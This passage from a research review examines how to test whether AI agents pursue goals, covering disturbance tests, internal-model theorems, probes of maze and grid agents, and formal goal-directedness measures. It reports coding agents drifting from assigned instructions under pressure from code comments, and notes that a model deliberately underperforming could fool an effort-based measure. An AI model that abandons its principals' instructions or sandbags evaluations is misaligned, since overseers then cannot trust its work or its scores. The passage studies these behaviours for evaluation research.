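In a harder version, several models put all their new money into the right stocks but did not correct the existing error, keeping the wrong stocks they had inherited. The handover changed both the portfolio and the history, so it is unclear which caused the failure. A tester could separate the two by giving some copies of a model the bad portfolio with a neutral history. The wording of the goal also mattered, since GPT-5 mini recovered fully only when the instructions explicitly said that the money already invested counted as part of the budget.

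In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) swapped the value assigned as the goal with the value favoured by the pressure. They gave coding agents 12 requests in a row, with a standing instruction to favour one value over another and comments in the code that argued for the opposite. When the instruction put efficiency ahead of security, GPT-5 mini was violating the instruction in every run by the ninth request. It showed no such drift when the instruction favoured security and the comments favoured efficiency. If following the instruction were the model's only goal, and the two sets of comments were equally persuasive, it should have drifted about equally in both cases. The asymmetry suggests that training had given the model a preference for security.

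Saebo and colleagues also ran every condition without the comments. Even then, some agents increasingly failed to follow an instruction to write passwords into the code. A second model checked these runs for deliberate violations and found none, so the researchers suspect that the agents failed because of limited ability. Without these runs, the failures would have looked like an effect of pressure from the comments.

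*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) concludes that the field still has no general criterion for goal drift, and that drift is hard to distinguish from acceptable adaptation, such as changing priorities after new intelligence. A thermostat doesn't raise this difficulty, because changing its set point by turning the dial is a different event from disturbing the temperature by opening a window. For a language-model agent, a new goal and a disturbance can both arrive as text. When Menon and colleagues put a contradictory goal in a user's message, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini kept to the original instructions in every run, while the Gemini 2.5 Flash models consistently followed the user. If the user had the authority to change the goal, the Gemini models correctly accepted a new set point; otherwise, they failed to reject a disturbance. The tester has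 to decide whether the user has that authority before the test begins.

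## Looking inside the network for a goal and a model

An engineer can open a thermostat and find the dial that sets its target temperature. If a trained network resists disturbances as a thermostat does, a tester might expect it to contain something that sets its goal in a similar way, and perhaps a model of its surroundings too. Several theorems connect successful control with internal models, but they help less in finding a goal because each takes the goal as given.

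### What "model" means in the good regulator theorem

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) wanted to show that anyone who regulates a complex system, such as the traffic around an airport, has to model it. They also hoped to give brain science a theoretical basis, since a brain that regulates its owner's survival would have to model its environment.

They judged a regulator by the *entropy* of the outcomes, which measures how unpredictable they are and is zero when the outcome is always the same. They proved that the simplest regulator that minimizes this entropy always responds to a given state of the system in the same way. Its response is therefore a function of the system's state, which is all "model" means in the theorem.

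Suppose an unheated room would be at 12, 14, 16 or 18 degrees depending on the weather, and a heater adds 8, 6, 4 or 2 degrees respectively, so the room is always at 20. The heater counts as a model because the weather determines its output. If the heater instead has two identical elements and switches between them at random, the room stays at 20, but the weather no longer determines which element is on, so this heater isn't a model. Conant and Ashby accept that such regulators exist and call them unnecessarily complex, so the "every" in their title is too strong.

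The word "model" is misleading too. John Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) points out that a regulator that merely copied its input to its output would qualify as a model, however complex the system. The proof also assumes that the regulator can see the system's whole state, so it has nothing to reconstruct. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) adds that a regulator that always does the same thing would qualify too. A reader commenting on Wentworth's post gave the example of a city whose streets fill with rubbish unless someone cleans them, and where cleaning only sometimes works. A regulator that does nothing gets the lowest entropy, because the streets are always full. Another reader replied that "good" here means good at keeping outcomes regular. That is a fair reading of the theorem's original paper, but not of the way people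 usually cite it.

Wentworth also describes a situation in which the best regulator must build a model. For example, a robot might study a building in the morning and learn only in the afternoon which room it has to reach. Suppose it stores as little as it can while still being able to choose the best route to any room. Suppose also that any difference in what it could infer about the building would change the best route to some room. Wentworth proves that what it stores must then be equivalent to the probabilities an ideal reasoner would give to each possible layout. A robot that always went to the same room could just store the route. Trained networks are seldom optimal, and training rarely forces them to store as little as possible, so the proof gives a reason to look for a model in a versatile network but doesn't guarantee that there is one.

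### A heater that remembers the weather

The engineers Francis and Wonham published a more precise result, the *internal model principle*, in 1976. Wonham (2018) states it in two parts. First, a controller that works from the error and regulates perfectly must contain an internal model. Second, a controller whose regulation stays perfect when the system's properties change slightly must both work from the error and contain an internal model. The internal model is a part that can generate the same kind of signal as the disturbances or targets the controller must handle.

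*Lecture Notes on Control System Theory and Design* (2020) gives the simplest case, a constant disturbance, for which the internal model is just an *integrator*, a running total of the error. Consider a heater that adjusts its output every hour by half the error:

new u = u + ½(r − x)

The set point *r* is 20 degrees, and the room starts at 20, with the heater supplying all 20 degrees. A warm spell then adds 10 degrees, taking the room to 30. The heater lowers its output by 5, which brings the room to 25, then to 22.5, 21.25 and so on over the following hours. The output stops changing only when the error is zero, so the room returns to exactly 20 whatever the size of the disturbance. The heater's stored output is then 10, which is the set point minus the disturbance, so anyone who knew the set point could work out the size of the warm spell from it.

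If the weather instead warms by 1 degree every hour, this heater leaves the room 2 degrees too warm for as long as the warming lasts. A second integrator would remove that error. To cancel a daily cycle, the controller needs a part that can itself oscillate once a day.

People often shorten the principle to the slogan, quoted in *Asymptotic tracking by funnel control with internal models* (2023), that a good regulator "must incorporate a model of the outside world". The integrator shows how small that model can be, since it contains nothing about walls, windows or seasons. The requirement applies only to perfect regulation, and the proportional heater does fairly well without any memory. *Robust Regulation of MIMO systems* (2017) proves a general version for controllers that stabilise the system, but notes that its condition may be too strong when the controller only has to reject disturbances.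 In *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) find one assumption in a standard derivation hard to motivate.

A tester can still use the principle to infer what an agent stores. An agent that recovers completely from a constant push but lags behind one that grows steadily probably stores something like a running total and nothing more elaborate.

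### Beliefs that an observer supplies

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove a theorem that covers every good regulator in a setting where time is discrete and nothing is random. The theorem can be this general because they let an observer supply the model.

The observer chooses which combinations of agent state and environment state are acceptable. The agent is a good regulator if some of those combinations form a set that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it. For example, a thermostat might switch a heater on at 20 degrees and off at 22, in a room that warms by 1 degree a minute when the heater is on and cools by 1 degree a minute when it is off. Once this cycle is under way, the room is always at 20 or 21 degrees when the heater is on, and at 21 or 22 when it is off.

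An observer can therefore interpret "on" as the belief that the room is at 20 or 21, and "off" as the belief that it is at 21 or 22. These beliefs change as a sensible person's would. Someone who thought the room was at 20 or 21, knew the heater was on and then read 22 on the thermometer would conclude that the room was at 22. The "off" belief is consistent with that conclusion but less precise, which the interpretation allows. Virgo and colleagues prove that an observer can interpret every good regulator this way.

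This interpretation also applies to a doorstop. A doorstop has only one state, so its single belief, that the door is somewhere in the acceptable range, never changes. By the same reasoning, Filan's bottle cap believes that there is water in the bottle. Virgo and colleagues call such models trivial and contrast them with that of a detective, whose beliefs change with each clue. Their theorem doesn't measure how trivial a model is, and it can't reveal an agent's goal, because the observer chose the acceptable states at the start.

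### Models in agents that accept many goals

Richens and colleagues require much more of an agent than good regulation. Their agent receives a goal and the history so far as inputs, and must do reasonably well at a wide range of goals, including long sequences of sub-goals. They prove that anyone who can query such an agent can recover a predictive model of its environment from its choices alone.

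The method relies on either-or goals. Suppose pulling a lever opens a door with some unknown probability. A tester tells a robot to press one of two buttons and then pull the lever ten times. If the robot presses the left button, it succeeds when the door opens at most three times. If it presses the right button, it succeeds when the door opens more than three times. A capable robot presses the button that makes success more likely. By changing "three" to other numbers and noting where the robot switches buttons, the tester can estimate the probability that the lever opens the door.

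Let *P* be the true probability that an action leads to a given next state, and P̂ the tester's estimate. Let *n* be the greatest number of sub-goals in a sequence, and δ the failure rate, so that the agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. Then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Suppose an outcome has a probability of 0.5. If an agent does at least half as well as the best possible agent on sequences of up to 101 sub-goals, its choices are enough to estimate that probability to within 0.1. With sequences of up to 11, the estimate could be off by about 0.32. Agents that care only about the next step need no model, and Richens and colleagues prove that their choices give no information about these probabilities.

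The proof assumes that the environment has finitely many states and fixed rules, and that the agent sees everything and can reach any state from any other. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the trained agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the proof's assumption about performance. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and they improved as the agents learned to handle longer sequences. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment.

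The CoinRun agent doesn't accept goals, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. A language-model agent is a better candidate because it does accept them. But the tester has to name each goal to recover the model, so the method can't discover a goal that nobody gave the agent. Richens and colleagues also stress that they prove only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it. *World model* is also a loose term. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) applies it to video generators and learned simulators, and observes that one can view even a policy as implicitly containing a model. To find out whether a network uses a model or a goal, researchers have to examine its *activations*, the numbers its units produce as it processes an input.

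### A language model's map of its grid

Arghal and colleagues did this with GPT-OSS-20B after testing its behaviour on grids of five sizes and six densities of walls. They made ten random grids of each kind and ran the agent ten times on each. About 97% of its moves in the 7-by-7 grids were among the best available, compared with 79% in the 15-by-15 grids.

Arghal and colleagues then altered the grids without making them harder, by reflecting them, rotating them, exchanging rows and columns, or swapping the start and the goal. None of these changes significantly affected the agent's performance across 300 pairs of grids. They conclude that the layout's incidental features don't drive the agent's behaviour. This evidence is weak if the starts and goals were already in random places. An agent with a habit of going right would then do better on some reflected grids and worse on others, and the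 differences would cancel out. A more informative test would compare the size of the change in performance within each pair, whether up or down, with the variation between repeated runs on the same grid.

Other grids contained a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When there was no door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. A third kind of grid had two equally short routes with a useless key on one of them, and the agent picked up the key in 67% of runs. It reached the goal in 71% of these runs, compared with 76% in identical grids without the key. The researchers suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games. If so, its training leads it to pursue keys even when its instructions don't make them a goal.

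They looked for a map inside the model with a *probe*, a small classifier that learns to read a property from a network's activations. They recorded activations just before the model began its written reasoning, and trained the probe to tell whether a given square held a wall, open floor, the agent or the goal. It was right about 70% of the time, and 76% on the 11-by-11 grids. A simpler, linear probe was right only 39% of the time on those grids. The decoded maps were blurred, with several neighbouring squares labelled as the goal, but the single best guess was on average less than two squares from the true position. Accuracy fell from 75% to 60% after the model had reasoned.

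A probe can find information that the network never uses. The network in the corridor that always outputs "right" still receives its position as an observation, so a probe might read that position perfectly from its first layer. Arghal and colleagues therefore checked whether the agent's moves made sense on the decoded maps, and on average 82.5% did. Of the moves that were wrong in the true grid, 58% were correct on the decoded map, which suggests that the agent was sometimes pursuing the goal with a wrong idea of where things were. Some of these matches must be due to chance, because there are only four possible moves and often two of them are best. In nearly every condition, the true grid also predicted the agent's moves better than the decoded map did. The researchers attribute this to reducing a blurred position to one square. Allowing several candidate squares improved the match, but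 it would for any agent, since more moves then count as correct.

They also trained a decoder to predict the agent's next ten moves from its activations, all at once so that earlier predictions couldn't influence later ones. It got the first move right 66% of the time using activations from after the agent had reasoned, and 42% using those from before. Activations from before the reasoning were better for predicting the first five moves together, but the decoder got all five right at most 7% of the time. Random guessing would get 25% for the first move and 0.1% for the first five, but these baselines are easy to beat because routes through a grid tend to repeat the same move. The researchers infer that reasoning replaces a rough long-range plan with a clearer choice of the next step.

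Finally, they tried to change the agent's behaviour through *activation patching*, which meant taking activations from a run in which the agent or the goal was in another square and inserting them into the original run. Patching a single layer never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts, while patching every layer always did. But replacing the grid's activations in every layer is much like showing the model the other grid, and replacing them just before the answer is much like giving it the other answer. So the study shows that the model's activations contain a rough map, but not whether the model uses the part that the probe reads to choose its moves.

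The grids were fully visible, so the agent did not need to remember a map between moves. When the researchers hid distant squares, GPT-OSS-20B retraced its steps and walked into known dead ends. GPT-5.1-Thinking made these mistakes too, and the researchers left such grids for later work. Wentworth's argument would give the strongest reason to expect a stored map in these partly hidden grids.

### Moving the cheese inside the network

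An earlier study, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), had more success with changing the target. It examined a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes. In training, the cheese was always somewhere in the top-right corner. When the cheese could be anywhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner. Three distances, including the distance from the cheese to the corner, predicted the network's choice with 82% accuracy, compared with 71% for always guessing "cheese". The network therefore seems to have at least two goals, and the layout of the maze influences which one it pursues.

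About halfway through the network, its activations form 128 *channels*, each a 16-by-16 grid that corresponds roughly to the maze. In 11 of these channels, the high values followed the cheese. The researchers replaced the activations in those channels with ones from another maze, then checked the network's preferred move at the point where the routes to the cheese and the corner diverge. The move changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore influence behaviour mainly, but not only, through the position of the cheese.

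Mini and colleagues then set a single activation, out of 32,768, to a high value. The network often went to the corresponding part of the maze instead of to the real cheese. It was harder to send the network to places far from its usual route to the corner. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better than editing one, and moving the real cheese worked better still. They infer that other parts of the network also track the cheese.

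Researchers can also alter a network's plans. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The network had no built-in planner, but the researchers used probes to find plans in its activations. When they altered those plans, the network's behaviour changed to match. This is better evidence of planning than decoding alone, because it shows that the network acts on the plans. The network's method resembles a search that works forwards from the start and backwards from the goal at once. The plans appeared at the same stage of training as the ability to play better when given extra time to compute.

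### Which internal number is the set point?

The strongest internal test for a goal is to change the suspected set point and see whether the system not only moves to the new target but also holds it against disturbances. Suppose an engineer opens the heater with the integrator and finds three unlabelled numbers: the set point, the sensor reading and the stored output. The room is at 20 degrees, and the engineer changes one number at a time.

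| Edit | Room settles at | After a 10-degree warm spell, settles at |
|---|---|---|
| Set point held at 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Sensor made to read 5 degrees too low | 25 | 25 |
| Stored output changed once to 25 | 20 | 20 |
| Stored output held at 25 | 25 | 35 |

Holding the stored output at 25 brings the room to the same temperature as changing the set point, so an engineer who looked only at that temperature might mistake one for the other. The warm spell distinguishes them, because the heater corrects for it after a set-point change but not while the output is held. Changing the output only once has no lasting effect, because the heater corrects the change like any other error.

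A false sensor reading has the same effect as a new set point, as it did in the proportional heater. The engineer can tell the two numbers apart without changing either, by opening a window. The sensor reading falls as the room cools, while the set point stays the same.

The edit to the maze network is open to a similar doubt. The 11 channels track the cheese's position, so a high value somewhere else may only make the network act as if the cheese were there. When Mini and colleagues subtracted the cheese's effect on the activations, the network often behaved as if there were no cheese, but adding that effect instead didn't make it seek cheese more. On this reading, they found where the network records its target's position but didn't change whatever makes it approach cheese. They also scored the edits by how likely the network was to go directly from its usual start to the new target. To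 test whether it still reaches that target when disturbed, a tester could keep the edit in place, start the network from every square and block the shortest routes. Edits of the same size elsewhere in the network would show how much of the effect comes simply from disrupting the network.

### Goals with no single location

A search for a set point can fail even when the system reliably pursues something. Arghal and colleagues interpret their 456 failures as a sign that the relevant information is spread across layers, so changing one layer leaves enough of it in the others. The room with two heaters had the same problem, since blocking either sensor alone didn't end control.

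The goal may also have no single location. Consider again the 9-by-9 grid and the program that steps towards (6, 6), and suppose it moves along its row to column 6 and then up or down to row 6. A table of 81 entries, each giving the program's move from one square, could replace it. The table would produce the same behavior, including the return to (6, 6) after every push, although no entry contains that target. A tester can move the program's target one square to the right by changing a 6 to a 7, but making the same change in the table requires altering all 18 entries in columns 6 and 7. Changing any one of them alone would look like a local fault.

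A disturbance test gives the right answer about both the program and the table on this grid. But if someone enlarges the grid to 20 by 20, the program will head for (6, 6) from every new square, while the table has no entries for the new squares.

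## How tests based on predicting behaviour compare

On the 9-by-9 grid, the program and the table both head for (6, 6), and anyone who knows this can predict where either will end up without looking inside it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett holds that this kind of predictive success justifies saying that a system has a goal. Since 2018, AI researchers have turned his idea into several formal measures, which are the main alternatives to the disturbance test.

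### A stone, a thermostat and a Go program

Dennett distinguishes two ways of predicting what something will do. Someone who takes the *physical stance* works from the laws of physics and what the thing is made of. Someone who takes the *intentional stance* treats it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and works out what such an agent would do.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares mechanical and goal-based descriptions of some simple cases. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why its path is a parabola, so the physical description is better. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when the room is below the setting" is about as short as "keep the room near the setting". A mechanical description of the network that chose moves for the Go program AlphaGo would be a huge list of weights, but "it wants to win at Go"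 takes a few words and predicts a good deal. The best description also depends on what the observer already knows and how much they can compute.

### Agent or device?

Orseau and colleagues turned the choice of stance into a probability. A *device*, in their terms, follows a rule from inputs to outputs, while an *agent* usually takes one of the best actions for some goal. If both are equally likely at the start, then

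P(agent | behaviour) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

Here M_agent is the probability of the observed actions if the system is an agent, averaged over all the goals under consideration. M_device is the probability of those actions if the system is a device, averaged over all the rules under consideration.

The researchers tested this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. They assumed that a device reacts only to the square in front of it and its own last move, and that an agent pursues one of the balloons. The test classified a triangle that ran in circles as a device, along with one that turned whenever it met a wall. It classified a triangle that went straight to a balloon as an agent. It did the same for one that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because the device model predicted that route even less well than the agent model did. A triangle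 that headed for one balloon and then switched to another looked like a device until the researchers allowed agents to change goals, and then it was clearly an agent.

For a triangle that moved at random for 100 steps, the probability of being a device was 0.92. That probability only compares the device description with the agent description, and both predicted the path worse than guessing at random among the four directions. Guessing gives any such path a probability of about e^−138.6, while the device description gave it e^−141.6 and the agent description e^−144.1.

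Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object in *Discovering Agents* that this method uses only what a system actually does. If a rock happens to be the right size to block a pipe, the method could classify it as an agent that wants to stop the water. The agent that outputs "right" whatever it observes raises the same problem, because "always go right" and "wants to be at the right-hand wall" predict the same moves in an empty corridor.

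### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replaced the choice between two categories with an amount, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* or MEG. The tester starts with a candidate goal, in the form of a *utility function* that assigns a number to each outcome. For every level of success at that goal, the tester works out the most random policy that achieves it. This builds in as few assumptions as possible about how the agent behaves, apart from how competent it is. MEG is the amount by which the best of these model policies outdoes random guessing at predicting the agent's actions:

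MEG = max over β of E[ Σ ( ln π_β(a | s) − ln(1/n) ) ]

The sum runs over the agent's decisions, and E is the average over its behaviour. π_β(a | s) is the probability that the model policy takes action *a* in state *s*, and *n* is the number of available actions. β represents competence. When β is zero, the model policy is random, and as β grows, the policy chooses the best action more reliably.

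Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. With a utility of 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it, the best prediction comes from β = ln 2, which also gives an 80% chance of going towards the cheese. Then

MEG = (0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that chooses at random scores 0. A mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time still scores 0.19, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could put a minus sign on such scores.

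They tested MEG on a windy 4-by-10 grid, where the agent has to reach a corner without being blown off a cliff. The best possible policy scored 37.8 for the true goal. When they enlarged the goal area, which made it easier to reach, the score fell to between 17 and 21, since doing well at an easy task is weaker evidence that the agent is pursuing the goal. In a separate experiment, a policy that made random moves a tenth of the time scored only 2.4, so an agent can pursue a goal and still score low if it makes errors of this kind. One likely reason is that the model policy makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones, whereas these random moves could send the agent over the cliff as easily as into an empty square.

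When the tester doesn't know the goal, a program can search for the utility function that best predicts the agent's behaviour. The search may miss it, so the resulting score is a lower bound. For the best policy with the smallest goal area, the search found a score of 34.3, less than the 37.8 for the true goal. The tester also has to restrict what the utility function can depend on. If it can depend on the agent's own actions, every policy without randomness gets the maximum score, because a utility function can reward exactly the actions the policy takes. Rosenblueth and colleagues had the same problem with behaviour that "may be interpreted" as directed to a goal.

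MEG is worse than the disturbance test at separating means from ends. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent's decisions affect an outcome only through an intermediate variable, its score for that variable is at least as high as its score for the outcome. An agent that works towards next week's results therefore also looks directed towards tomorrow's. This helps a tester who can't wait a week, but the score can't show which of the two the agent would give up for the other.

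For someone testing a trained agent, the most serious limit of MEG is that it only describes behaviour in the situations where the tester recorded it. In CoinRun's training levels, the goals of reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end predicted the agent's moves about equally well, so MEG would have given them similar scores. MacDermott and colleagues suggest measuring MEG on behaviour under interventions, but leave this to later work. A tester could do this with the runs from a disturbance test, by checking which candidate goal best predicts what the agent does after someone pushes it or moves the coin.

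### Recognising how a policy arose

In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) compare two ways of generating a policy. The first draws it at random from all possible policies. The second draws a reward function at random and finds a policy that does nearly as well as possible on it. They define a policy's goal-directedness as its probability under the second method divided by its probability under the first. In practice, they train a classifier to predict which method produced a policy. If the two methods are equally common and the classifier assigns the second a probability of 80%, the score is 0.8/0.2, or 4.

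In 10,000 small artificial worlds, the most useful clue to goal-directedness was whether the policy stayed in the same state. Policies that kept moving and reached many states scored higher. By that standard, the agent that always goes right would probably look goal-directed until it reached the wall.

Xu and Rivera also made the method work on a language model's internal activations. They trained some copies of LLaMA-2-7B on the error across every piece of each answer to a maths problem, and others on the error on a single random piece. The single piece stood in for a rare reward, which Xu and Rivera expect to favour far-sighted policies. The classifier then correctly ranked copies trained on a different set of problems, including some trained on ten pieces per answer. This is good evidence that the training method leaves a recognisable trace, but it doesn't show whether the copies trained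 on a single piece pursue outcomes any more than the others do. Disturbing the copies would help to answer that.

### Would it have acted differently?

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would follow a different policy if its actions had different effects. Their example is a mouse on ice with a square on either side. When it heads for one square, it slips to the other 25% of the time, and the cheese is on the right 90% of the time and on the left otherwise. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If the ice were slippery enough to raise the chance of slipping to 75%, going right would succeed only 30% of the time and going left 70%. A mouse that was after the cheese and learned of the change would start going left.

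This differs from a disturbance, which moves the mouse but doesn't change the effects of its actions. A thermostat handles disturbances well, but if someone replaces the heater with a cooler, it will keep cooling a cold room. Kenton and colleagues therefore don't count it as an agent, although they do count the thermostat together with its designers, who would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler. Likewise, they count a neural network's training process as an agent, but generally not the finished network, whose weights are frozen.

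Their criterion also separates means from ends. Suppose the mouse learns that its position no longer affects whether it gets cheese. If it then ignores changes in the ice, its position mattered only as a means of getting cheese, but if it still adjusts to reach the right-hand square, it wanted to be there regardless of the cheese.

MacDermott and colleagues, two of whom also worked on *Discovering Agents*, later criticised the definition because someone must label which variables are mechanisms, such as the slipperiness of the ice. The definition gives different answers about whether the same mouse is an agent, depending on whether its description includes these labels.

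Learning that the agent was the training process doesn't much help someone worried about a particular trained network. The CoinRun agent, for example, ran past the coin with its weights frozen. But a network with frozen weights can still adapt within a run. If a tester swapped the effects of the commands "left" and "right", a language-model agent could detect the swap from the results and reverse its commands. The network on the 9-by-9 grid, if it has no memory, would keep walking away from its target. It would therefore be useful to add command swapping to a disturbance test, as a separate item that a thermostat should fail.

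### Effort measured against ability

All these measures have trouble with an agent that tries hard and performs badly. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, address this by comparing an agent's performance with what its own abilities would allow. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and score it as

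GD = (R − R₀) / (R_c − R₀)

where *R* is the agent's average result, R₀ is the average result of acting at random, and R_c is the best average result that the agent's abilities allow.

For example, an agent has to build the tallest tower it can from two of five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. Random pairs average 15 cm. Suppose one agent measures the blocks well enough to average 17 cm but averages only 16.5. It gains 1.5 cm over random pairs out of a possible 2 cm, so it scores 0.75. Another agent measures so badly that it could average only 16 cm, and it does. It builds shorter towers but scores 1, because it does as well as its measurements allow.

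Everitt and colleagues found R_c by testing the parts of each task separately. In the tower task, the agent can measure a block as often as it likes, but each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. They first asked the model only to estimate the height of one block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 towers by adding errors of that size to the true heights and picking the two blocks that seemed tallest.

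There were four tasks, each with three, four or five blocks:

- *Information gathering* was the tower task.
- *Cognitive effort* meant dividing blocks of known height into two towers as nearly equal as possible.
- *Plan and execute* added the job of building those towers. A fifth of the model's actions turned into random ones, and a fifth of the replies included an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia.
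- The *combined task* was the same, except that the model also had to measure the blocks.

The researchers ran eight older models 30 times on each task: Google DeepMind's Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash; OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o; and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest, but even they seemed to fall slightly short on the two tasks that involved measuring. According to a forum post about the study, *GDM paper*, these two models scored over 95% and GPT-4 over 70%.

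The models usually failed by measuring too little. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and continued without doing so. Two of its readings, 10.17 and 10.29 cm, differed by far less than the typical error of nearly a centimetre. Averaging four measurements of each block would have halved that error.

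A model's score also did not always match its performance. No model did the plan-and-execute task perfectly, but the top two scored very high because they built towers about as well within it as they did when building was the only task. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o did the building task almost perfectly on its own, but were no better than the others at the full task, so they scored lower. Longer text could have caused such drops, so the researchers led the Gemini models through the steps one at a time without clearing the text. The models generally did better this way than when left to do the whole task, which suggests that length was not the main cause. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but it still fell well short of what it could do.

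One of their extra tests resembles a disturbance test. A model builds a tower of 15 blocks, the tower falls, and the model can rebuild it or give up. Except for the Gemini models, models that scored higher on the main tasks also tended to rebuild more.

The method assumes that a model tries harder on a small task than on a large one. A model that was equally lazy on both, or deliberately underperformed on both, would appear to have little ability and full motivation. The forum post adds that the method works only for tasks that divide cleanly into parts, and that top scores above 95% leave little room to tell whether later models are more goal-directed. The score also measures only how well a model pursues the goal in its instructions. Everitt and colleagues point out that training may have taught models to keep answers short and finish promptly, so a model that takes only one measurement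 may be pursuing another goal.

### Four systems under five tests

The clumsy walker is the agent in the corridor that heads for its target but takes a quarter of its steps the wrong way. Two of the verdicts on the thermostat and three of those on the random policy come from the papers, and the others come from applying the definitions.

| System | Disturbance test | Agent or device | MEG | Would it adapt? | Effort against ability |
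|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Controls the temperature it senses | Borderline | High | Not an agent | No subtasks to test |
| Marble in a bowl | Controls nothing | Device | High, if its moves count as decisions | Not an agent | No subtasks to test |
| Random policy | Corrects nothing | Device | 0 | Not an agent | 0 |
| Clumsy walker | Recovers slowly | Agent, if runs start from both sides of the target | Low | Not an agent if it can't relearn | Close to 1 |

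If a tester treats each of the marble's movements as a decision, the goal of reaching the bottom predicts them very well, and the MEG formula doesn't prevent the tester from treating them this way. Tests that intervene by blocking a sensor or replaying actions exclude the marble, because it has no sensors or actions.

The walker scores low on MEG because its steps are hard to predict. Knowing its goal improves predictions over guessing by at most 0.13 per step, out of a possible 0.69. A disturbance test with a short time limit would penalise the walker just as much. A tester could allow for this by asking it to take single steps towards the target. If a quarter of those also go wrong, its slow recovery comes from weak ability, and its effort score should be close to 1. The protocol for trained networks uses a controller with a known goal to show whether recovery is possible at all, but the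 agent's own measured abilities are a fairer standard.

### Is there anything objective to measure?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system. They support this with a series of cases, several of which look different once a tester can intervene.

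In the first case, a mouse looks for cheese in a grid that has none. No route is better than any other, so searching looks the same as wandering. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that the definition behind MEG is too permissive, but this mouse's MEG score is 0, which is too strict if the mouse is searching. A tester can put cheese in the grid, just as one can add the missing contract to the company's files. In another case, the mouse faces a black hole that will swallow it whichever way it goes. The tester can move the mouse to a place where its direction matters.

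Rajcic and Søgaard argue that a goal need not be fully represented inside an agent. Their example is another mouse, which finds cheese by looking for something yellow. Offering it a yellow sponge and some white cheese would show which property guides it, being yellow or being cheese, just as the test with the yellow gem and red line did for the maze agent.

They also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that a classifier couldn't tell from the raw weights which task a network had learned. They conclude that networks can realise the same goal in too many ways for a probe to recognise it. The result counts against reading goals from weights, but running each network on a few examples from both tasks would probably have shown immediately which task it had learned.

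Tests based on predicting behaviour are harder to apply when two mice compete for the same cheese, because each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, and the calculations soon become intractable. A disturbance test doesn't require calculating the best move, so the tester can replace one mouse with a scripted one and see what the other restores. But the result holds only for that script, because the mouse might behave differently towards a rival that reacts to it.

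Intervention does not remove the problem of granularity. An experimenter may still be unable to tell whether the mouse wants any cheese or only cheese before tomorrow, just as the dog might want to be outside only until next Tuesday. Arghal and colleagues cite a 2016 result by Amin and Singh that an experimenter who can design the agent's environments can, in principle, identify its goal. The result assumes that the agent sees everything, acts optimally and generalises perfectly, and Arghal and colleagues doubt that language-model agents meet these conditions. No experiment can separate some goals. Rajcic and Søgaard give the example of an astronaut travelling to the Evening Star, which is the planet Venus. No disturbance could move the Evening Star without moving Venus, so an experiment could not show which of the two the astronaut has as a goal, though the distinction does not affect predictions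 of where the astronaut will land.

The tester still has to choose which variable to disturb, by how much, and where the agent ends and its surroundings begin. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that a score means little without these choices, but once testers agree on them, the score is not a matter of opinion. If two testers warm the room by 10 degrees and compare the live heater with its recorded output, both will find that the heater cancels nine tenths of the change, even if only one of them thinks that heaters have goals.

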